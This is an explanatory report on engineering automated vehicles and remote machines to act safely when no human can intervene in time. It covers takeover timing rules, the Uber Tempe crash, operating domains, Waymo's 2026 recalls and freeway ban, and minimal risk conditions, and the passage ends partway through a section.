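# Managing risk in autonomous vehicles and remote machines when no human can step in at once

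## What changes when no human can step in at once

Automated vehicles are cars, aircraft, ships, submersibles and spacecraft whose movements a computer controls for some or all of a journey. Many of them carry nobody who could take over. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes robotaxi fleets working without drivers in the United States and China. Pilotless aircraft, Mars rovers and survey submersibles have worked with nobody aboard for decades. When something goes wrong on such a machine, the people responsible for it may be far away, busy or out of contact. The machine has to manage without them for the first seconds, or possibly for hours or days in space or under water. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do during that time, and find evidence that this will be safe enough.

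### Three times that decide whether oversight can work

Whether a person can serve as a safeguard depends on three durations. The *time to harm* runs from the appearance of a hazard to the injury or loss it will cause if nothing intervenes. The *human response time* runs from the appearance of the hazard until a person's action takes effect. It includes the time for the signal to reach the person, any delay if they are attending to something else, the time they need to understand the scene, and the time for their command to travel back. It also includes the time the action itself takes, since a car does not stop the instant someone presses the brake. The *safe time alone* is how long the machine can hold off the harm on its own.

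Human oversight cannot prevent harm when the human response time exceeds the time to harm, because even a skilled person would act too late. The machine's safe time must then last until human action takes effect or, if no help is coming, until the machine reaches a state in which it needs none.

If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will reach them in 2.9 seconds unless it brakes. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), stops the car in about 14 metres, so someone or something has to start braking within 1.9 seconds. A driver who is watching the road can usually do that, but one who is reading email probably cannot, and a remote operator also has to deal with the delay in the video link.

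A small drone heading for a power line has similarly little time, but once clear of obstacles it can hover until its battery runs low, which gives a pilot who has lost the connection some minutes to restore it. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover's wheel from rolling over an edge. A rover that halts, however, can usually stay where it is for days if it keeps up its power and temperature. A submersible under sea ice is worse off because radio hardly carries through seawater, the ice blocks the way up, and halting only runs down the battery. Its safe time alone has to cover the whole trip back to open water. Delay alone is a poor measure of danger, since a stopped rover can tolerate a delay of many minutes and a car in traffic can't tolerate two seconds.

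### How an automated vehicle works, and two ways it goes wrong

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains one of the most detailed public descriptions of an automated car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, wrote the report after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Software combined their readings to detect objects, track them, and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where each object would go from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, if the software classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned it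 the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used these predictions to plan the car's path and speed, then sent the plan to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Each step depends on the one before it, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If the system misclassifies an object, it assigns the object the wrong goal and predicts the wrong path. The planner, though working correctly, then steers around a path the object will not take.

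Classification usually relies on machine learning. Engineers train a model on many labelled examples instead of writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. This makes classification possible but also very hard to check. Engineers can test a brake against a requirement such as "full pressure within a fifth of a second of the command", but they have no comparable requirement that covers every person in every coat, posture and light, pushing every object a person might push. Without a complete specification, they can only test a sample of situations, and a good score is evidence only about situations similar to those tested. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

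The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from an engineering standards body that most people in the field know by its number, J3016. Its basic terms are these:

- The **dynamic driving task** is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it.
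- An **automated driving system** (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis.
- The **operational design domain** (ODD) is the set of conditions for which its designers built it, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.
- **Fallback** is the response when a relevant failure occurs or the vehicle leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.
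- A **minimal risk condition** is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The movement that gets the vehicle there is a minimal risk manoeuvre.

J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving task and supervises the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the ADS does all of it while engaged. According to SAE International, a level records the roles the design gives the person and the system, not how well either performs. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is therefore still the driver. J3016 is not a safety standard, and *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) argues that a Level 2 or Level 3 car that meets only J3016's minimum requirements is unlikely to be acceptably safe.

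Vehicles fail in two ways that need different remedies. A part such as a radar or power supply can break, or every part can work as its makers intended while the design is inadequate for the situation. The car industry has a separate standard for each. Hua and colleagues list ISO 26262, on "functional safety", for electrical and electronic systems and their malfunctions, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", for hazards that arise from functional limitations or misuse without any hardware or software fault. The difference matters when a machine is supposed to call for help. A self-check can detect a dead radar and trigger a request, but it finds nothing wrong when the software has misinterpreted the scene, so no request goes out.

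### Who supplies the fallback: Level 3 and Level 4

At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person, called the fallback-ready user in J3016, must be ready to take over when the system requests it. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry based on J3016, describes someone who is qualified and able to drive, and who is receptive to the system's requests and to evident vehicle failures. This person does not have to watch the road. Under J3016, the ADS is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Its designers may prevent a person from taking over if a takeover would raise the risk of a crash.

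A car that can sometimes pull over unaided is still a Level 3 car. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 3 system that can handle the failure elsewhere may be unable to do so there, so it needs a person to take over.

Regulators have had to put numbers on "several seconds". *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The January 2023 amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

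Under the regulation, the system issues a takeover request, or "transition demand", as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected event such as roadworks, and it keeps driving meanwhile. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may start the manoeuvre at once. The target deceleration is normally no more than 4 m/s². The car stops with its hazard lights on, either in its own lane or, if the system can change lanes for this purpose, in the least risky stopping place it can reach.

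For events known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in the 10 seconds and another 160 while braking, so the request must come more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

The rule also requires the car to check that someone is available to take over. An empty seat for more than a second, or an unbuckled belt, triggers a handover request. The system must also have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, then issues the request within 15 seconds. Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after showing both signs could go some 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h,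 the car would have to drive itself safely for about two kilometres in that time.

When a collision is seconds away and braking below 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, without waiting for the driver. In terms of the three times, this is the right division between system and driver, because the regulation leaves the driver only problems that can wait ten seconds and requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond.

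It is less clear whether ten seconds is enough. Hua and colleagues report that earlier studies suggested about 7 seconds for a safe takeover, and that 10 is often enough when the driver has been doing something undemanding. Drivers can need longer if an obstacle appears suddenly or they are absorbed in a task, and the review finds no universally accepted threshold. It also cites studies in which people slept, left the driver's seat or drove under the influence. A sleeping driver has to rely on what the car can do by itself. By August 2025, when the review was written, three makers had sold Level 3 cars. If the driver did not respond, cars from Mercedes-Benz and BMW stopped in their lane, while Honda's moved to the outermost lane or, where there was one, the shoulder.

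### The Tempe crash and automation complacency

According to the NTSB, Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its software was still in development. During tests, an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in emergencies. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

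| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
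| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and worked as designed. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians.

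The braking rules made things worse. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. No alert sounded when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not use it to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid interference between radars. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash, with that system active and ideal sensors, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

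Only the operator could still have prevented the crash, and only by seeing the pedestrian before the software recognised the emergency. The software did so 1.2 seconds before impact, and stopping from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds even with the hardest braking the road allowed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console. Her last glance there began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

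The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but there are reasons to look beyond one employee's misconduct. Uber seldom reviewed its in-car video, yet in the ten months or so before the crash it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one. The investigators linked her distraction to *automation complacency*, in which people pay too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. They cite evidence from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at catching failures in systems that rarely fail, so each improvement in the automation tends to make the person monitoring it less likely to catch a failure. This operator had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode.

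An attentive human watcher would probably have prevented this death, but an instruction to stay alert is a weak way to keep someone attentive. Koopman makes the same point about cars on sale to the public in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, writing that safety at Level 2 depends on the supervisor being able to intervene effectively, which is "easier said than done". When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that raised an alert if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. To improve the car's safe time alone, Uber also revised the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop withholding emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the car with the revised software began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact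 and did not hit the pedestrian.

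## Operating limits, and noticing when they have been crossed

The simplest way to protect a car that must cope alone is to keep it out of situations it can't handle. This is the purpose of an operational design domain (ODD). Engineers write one by listing attributes of the driving environment, giving each a permitted range, and adding exclusions.

The operating limits in the table come from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Waymo is the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved these limits in November 2025. The right-hand column, which does not come from Waymo, gives the usual way to check each limit.

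| Attribute | Permitted range | How a car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped parts of northern and southern California | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks, driveways | Map |
| Speed | All speed limits | Map and road signs |
| Time | Day and night | Clock |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road | Sensors, forecasts and interpretation of camera images |

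The approved limits are broad, but Waymo may narrow them considerably at any time, for some or all cars, by hour, place or weather. Waymo says the system can reach a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside its limits.

The car must start a trip only when conditions are within its operational design domain (ODD) and likely to stay there. During the trip, it must detect when it is about to leave the ODD and begin a fallback early enough to complete it before reaching conditions it can't handle.

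The third duty quantifies the second. To stop before a hazard, a car needs a warning distance of at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. At 65 mph (105 km/h), with a delay of one second and moderate braking of 3 m/s², that distance is 170 metres. If the software first recognises a row of cones at 100 metres, the car will still be doing about 46 mph when it reaches them. Braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in about 90 metres, but on a busy freeway that risks a collision from behind.

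### What a car can sense, infer or learn only from others

A car can accurately check whether it is inside a map boundary. A limit such as "widespread snow or ice accumulation" is much harder to check, because it contains no number and the software has to interpret images to apply it. Engineers can replace it with a testable limit, such as a maximum share of the lane markings hidden by snow, but the car still has to estimate that share. Sensors can barely detect some other conditions. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of a flood without measuring its depth, and a car may not be able to tell how slippery a road is until its wheels begin to slide.

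Some operating limits have to be sent to the car. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state's 2026 rules let emergency officials send a manufacturer an electronic request to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. That is fast enough to route cars around a burning building several streets away, but too slow for a car approaching a police officer who has just stepped into the road, because at 65 mph it travels 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

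A car can also meet something its software handles badly without leaving its ODD. If a lorry drops a load of mattresses across two lanes of an approved road on a dry afternoon, every attribute in the table stays within range, and a program that compares conditions with the table raises no alarm. Uber's test car in Tempe was on a route its fleet had driven tens of thousands of times when it failed to interpret a woman pushing a bicycle, so checking the ODD would not have prevented her death. A car can also leave its ODD without facing anything new, as when it crosses the edge of its approved map onto a street exactly like the last one.

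### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

For scenes like these, engineers need to measure how far a scene is from what the software was trained on. The measure that is easiest to obtain comes from the classifier itself. A typical classifier gives each class a raw score *z*, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one by dividing e^*z* for each class by the sum of e^*z* over all classes. If a mattress gets raw scores of 5 for "vehicle", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "bicycle", the share for "vehicle" is 98 per cent. This means only that "vehicle" scored far higher than the other options, which did not include "mattress". A low top share is a useful warning, but a high one is weak evidence that the software has interpreted the scene correctly.

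A second method is to train several models for the same task, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to match on familiar scenes. If one model classifies an object as a vehicle with high confidence and another classifies it as a pedestrian with equal confidence, the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down. The method takes more computing power, and models trained on similar data can give the same wrong answer.

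Anomaly detectors model ordinary input. One common design turns each training image into a list of numbers that summarise its content, then measures how far a new image lies from the average, allowing for how much each number normally varies. With a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Another design trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Both measure novelty, which is only loosely related to danger. A bus with a new advertising wrap may score high, while traffic cones closing off a lane full of workers may score low because the cones themselves look ordinary.

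Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, are an attempt to capture that meaning. To judge whether a lane is open, such a model can draw on written knowledge about roadworks, police signals or floods that may be rare in driving data. It might infer that a stop sign printed on a billboard does not apply to traffic. However, these models describe things that are not there, miss small or distant objects, and change their answers when the question is worded differently. They are also slow, and a car at 65 mph travels 58 metres during a two-second wait for an answer. A sensible design runs a fast anomaly detector all the time, calls the slower model only when the detector flags something, and slows the car while it waits.

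Researchers usually judge these detectors by how many strange scenes they catch and how often they raise an alarm over ordinary ones. They often report the false-alarm rate at the setting that catches 95 per cent of the anomalies in a test set. A detector with good test results can still be useless on the road, where dangerous anomalies are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a detector checks one scene a second, catches 95 per cent of dangerous anomalies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, then in just under three hours of driving the detector will probably catch the one dangerous scene the car meets, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, enough to stop the car every minute or two if it stopped for each one.

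Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut false alarms from one in a hundred to one in a million. But successive images of the same road share the same light and odd objects, so the real gain is much smaller. Requiring three would also lower the detection rate, to 86 per cent under the same assumption, and delay the reaction by two more seconds. Uber made a similar trade-off when it had its software withhold hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The test sets are also limited, because they contain only the strange things that somebody thought to include.

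### Flooded roads

Waymo's record in 2026 shows how these difficulties arise in service. Much of the detail comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, and seldom has to bring the cars into a workshop.

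On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted its operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later. It filed the recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, on 6 May. The report describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads when a lane might be too deeply flooded to cross.

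The software detected the hazard, at least well enough to slow the car down. Its mistake was to treat the hazard as something to drive through carefully, so a better detector of unfamiliar scenes would have added little.

Waymo's first remedy changed the operating limits. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, faster road. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall. The interim measure makes sense because it is easier for the company to predict whether a stretch of road is likely to flood that night than for a car to judge whether it can cross the water. However, cars also avoid many roads that turn out to be dry, and the protection is only as good as the forecast. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, citing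 extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

### Closed freeway lanes

The day after that suspension, Waymo announced that it was taking its cars off freeways, for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into roadworks. The cars did not recognise the signs, and Waymo's information about closures did not make up for this detection failure. Since the roadworks were planned, Waymo could have kept the cars away by giving them details of the closure before they set out.

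Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the system had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs. A car that doesn't recognise the closure needs better perception or better information. If it recognises the cones but crosses them to keep away from, say, a slowing lorry, the planner needs to weigh the two hazards differently. Waymo's explanation doesn't specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

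The written limits did not prevent either set of events. In California, Waymo's approved ODD included freeways at all speed limits and all hours, and did not exclude roadworks. A car checking itself against those limits would have found no violation as it drove through the cones. An ODD this broad requires the driving software to recognise every temporary closure as part of ordinary driving.

The recall that Waymo first reported to NHTSA on 17 June covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to use freeways without a driver. The company had begun installing new software the day before. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a zone.

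The software doesn't need to be sure something is wrong before it slows the car. Halving the car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives the sensors longer to look at the cones. If the alarm is false, slowing down is also less harmful than a full stop, though driving slowly on a fast road carries some risk.

### California's restriction

Waymo's cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and the whole fleet had the new software four days later. The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars still entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty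 Controlling Its Vehicles*.

Eleven incidents in six weeks show that the June remedy was insufficient, though it may still have lowered the failure rate. To calculate whether it did, one would need to know how many closures the cars met in each period and how many they handled correctly, and a list of failures contains neither number.

In a separate incident on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. The video shows what the car did but not why. The software may have failed to recognise the police vehicles, or it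 may have recognised them but treated them as slow traffic to overtake. Even a system that can recognise a police car still has to work out that several of them driving slowly and weaving are ordering traffic to stay back.

The DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November that barred the company from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in a statement to the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department had found that the vehicles' repeated entries into zones where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Groveman told KQED that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Regulators had already seen Waymo repair the fault once, so a promise of another software update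 was less persuasive.

The restriction works where detection had not, because a car can identify freeways from its map. But it also rules out every open freeway to avoid a few closed lanes. Waymo went further than the order required and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The other, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A car has to both recognise a signal and keep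 following it after losing sight of the person who gave it, much as Uber's software needed to keep track of where a pedestrian had been. Waymo completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November, however, it still had no final remedy for them, and its driverless cars remained off freeways. Before California lifts its restriction, Potter writes, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no timetable.

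## Minimal risk and safe states: when stopping is not enough

Waymo told California that a car that encounters conditions outside its approved limits can reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International's J3016 defines an MRC as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but it does not limit the remaining risk, so meeting the definition does not establish how much protection the stop gives.

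For a Level 4 system, J3016 allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the circumstances. The car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive itself back to a depot. If a failure leaves the automated driving system (ADS) unable to control the vehicle at all, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. J3016 calls this a *failure mitigation strategy*.

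"Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the car can still reach with whatever is working. A car with working steering, a clear view to the side and an empty shoulder can get the risk very low. If the same car can only brake, the best it can do may be to stop in the middle lane of a freeway at night, which also satisfies the definition.

### Attainable, expected and safe

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, points out a logical problem with defining a minimal risk condition (MRC) as whatever state an automated driving system can reach. In an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he notes that any system that manages to stop would then have reached an MRC. But the ability to reach an MRC without human help separates Level 4 from Level 3. A system that simply brakes in its lane when the driver fails to respond would therefore count as Level 4, leaving no systems in Level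 3.

Smith proposes replacing the single term MRC with two. The *attainable* MRC is the state the car can reach, given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* MRC is the state it should reach, given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is a stop outside the traffic lanes, unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

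Suppose a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. Even a perfect ADS might be unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane, with hazard lights on and a call for help, is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. But suppose the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may then be the best condition the ADS can attain, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the engine, wheels and road would all have allowed the car to get there. In Smith's terms, the ADS has failed, even if it did the best it could with what still worked.

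Under this scheme, a manufacturer cannot lower the standard by fitting fewer sensors or leaving out a backup power supply. Smith concedes that it is hard to say where an ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a car designed for automation from the start.

An expected minimal risk condition (MRC) can still be dangerous, as when a car with a broken driveshaft is stopped in the fast lane. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define a *safe state* as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and assume a threshold above which a system is unsafe. A car finds its MRC by comparing its available options, but engineers decide whether the result is a safe state by comparing its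 risk with a limit that stays the same however few options the car has. A car can also be in a safe state while driving normally.

Official documents disagree on whether a minimal risk condition (MRC) is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Section 482B.Sec. 5* (2023) defines an MRC as a condition in which the vehicle "achieves a reasonably safe state". A robotaxi stuck in the fast lane could therefore have reached an MRC under J3016 but not under Nevada's rule.

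The United Nations has dropped the word "minimal" in favor of the term *mitigated risk condition*. Its forum for vehicle rules, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UNECE (2026). "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. It describes a car stopped in a traffic lane more accurately than "minimal" does, but neither word sets a limit on the risk.

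UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance to accompany the rules, explains that the rules specify when a system must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it should do so or where the car should end up. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be completely stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The document's examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

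This freedom affects what regulators will learn about bad stops. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to SAE's April proposal, *ADS* (2026), the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. On the same day, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that every system must at least aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving its ODD. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* scheduled a revised version to go before the UN working party in September.

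### How a car chooses where to stop

*Intelligent transport systems* (2024), part 1 of ISO 23793, sorts minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs), which take a car to its minimal risk condition (MRC), by how much control they need. In a *straight stop*, the simplest type, the car controls its braking but does not steer to follow the lane. In an *in-lane stop*, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. A *shoulder stop* takes the car out of the traffic lanes, so it has to find a suitable space and cross to it safely.

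The difference between the first two matters on a bend. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 65 mph needs about 140 metres to stop. If it went straight where the road curved with a radius of one kilometre, it would end up about 10 metres, or nearly three lanes, to the side of its lane. A straight stop is therefore a last resort for a car that can no longer steer or detect the lane.

ISO requires the ADS to choose the type of manoeuvre that best suits the state of the vehicle and the traffic, but does not prescribe an algorithm. Given what each type needs, a sensible order is to check first whether the ADS can still steer and locate the lane. If it can, it then checks whether there is a free shoulder and whether the remaining sensors cover any lane the car must cross. It should keep checking during the manoeuvre, because a second failure or a van parked on the shoulder may force it to switch to another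 type.

According to ISO, an MRM aims to stop the car in the safest way achievable, not as quickly as possible, so it is not an emergency stop. Collision avoidance continues during the manoeuvre. The car may break a traffic rule if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A brief halt within the ODD to let a downpour pass is not an MRM, because the system can still drive.

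ISO's 2024 document gives detailed requirements and tests only for the two kinds of stop in a traffic lane. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a project registered in August 2024, is to cover stopping on the shoulder. From July 2027, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 will require Level 3 systems in new vehicle types to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre when the driver does not take over, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A car that could stop only in its own lane, as the Level 3 cars from Mercedes-Benz and BMW did, would not comply.

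### Lane, shoulder or exit: a worked comparison

In this example, an automated car on a freeway develops a fault. It can still drive slowly, but the fault may get worse. The car can stop in its lane, cross to the shoulder, or continue for four minutes to an exit and park. Someone will collect it 20 minutes after it stops. Every input in the table is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| | Stop in lane | Reach shoulder | Limp to exit |
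|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of a collision during the manoeuvre | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Assumed chance that it causes serious injury | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Assumed chance of a collision per minute once stopped | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Assumed chance that it causes serious injury | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Serious-injury crashes per 100,000 events, during the manoeuvre | 1 | 10 | 40 |
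| The same, during a 20-minute wait | 300 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 301 | 16 | 40 |

The risk of the manoeuvre is the chance of a collision multiplied by the chance that it causes serious injury. For the wait, the chance of a collision is per minute, so the risk is also multiplied by the number of minutes. For example, a 20-minute wait in the traffic lane, with a 1/2,000 chance of a collision each minute and a 0.3 chance that it causes serious injury, has a risk of 1/2,000 × 20 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 300 in 100,000.

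With these inputs, the shoulder is the best choice. Stopping in the lane is the safest manoeuvre, but waiting there is by far the most dangerous. The exit is the safest place to wait, but driving there is riskier than stopping and waiting on the shoulder combined.

The ranking depends on the inputs, especially the waiting time. If the car could move off again within about 37 seconds, stopping in the lane would carry the least risk. If nobody could collect it for more than about an hour and three quarters, limping to the exit would be better than waiting on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane would also be the right choice if sensor damage raised the chance of a collision on the way to the shoulder above about 3 per cent, as with Smith's car after the deer strike.

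If we also assume a limit of 10 serious-injury crashes per 100,000 events for the time after the car has stopped, the shoulder and the exit are safe states but the traffic lane is not. If the steering has failed, the lane is still the car's MRC, even though its risk is 30 times the limit. The shoulder meets the limit only if the wait is shorter than 33 minutes, so a slow recovery service can make it unsafe.

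How often the manoeuvre happens also matters. According to Kröger and Brettin's later paper on leaving an MRC, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging a condition by a combination of how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. If a car had to stop in its lane once in 10,000 hours of driving, the 301 crashes per 100,000 events would come to about three per ten million hours. A manufacturer might find that average acceptable, but it would not reduce the risk to a passenger whose car had already stopped in the lane.

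### When stopping does harm

The usual argument for stopping is that a slower car hits things less hard and has more time to avoid them. But a stationary car can still be hit or be in the way.

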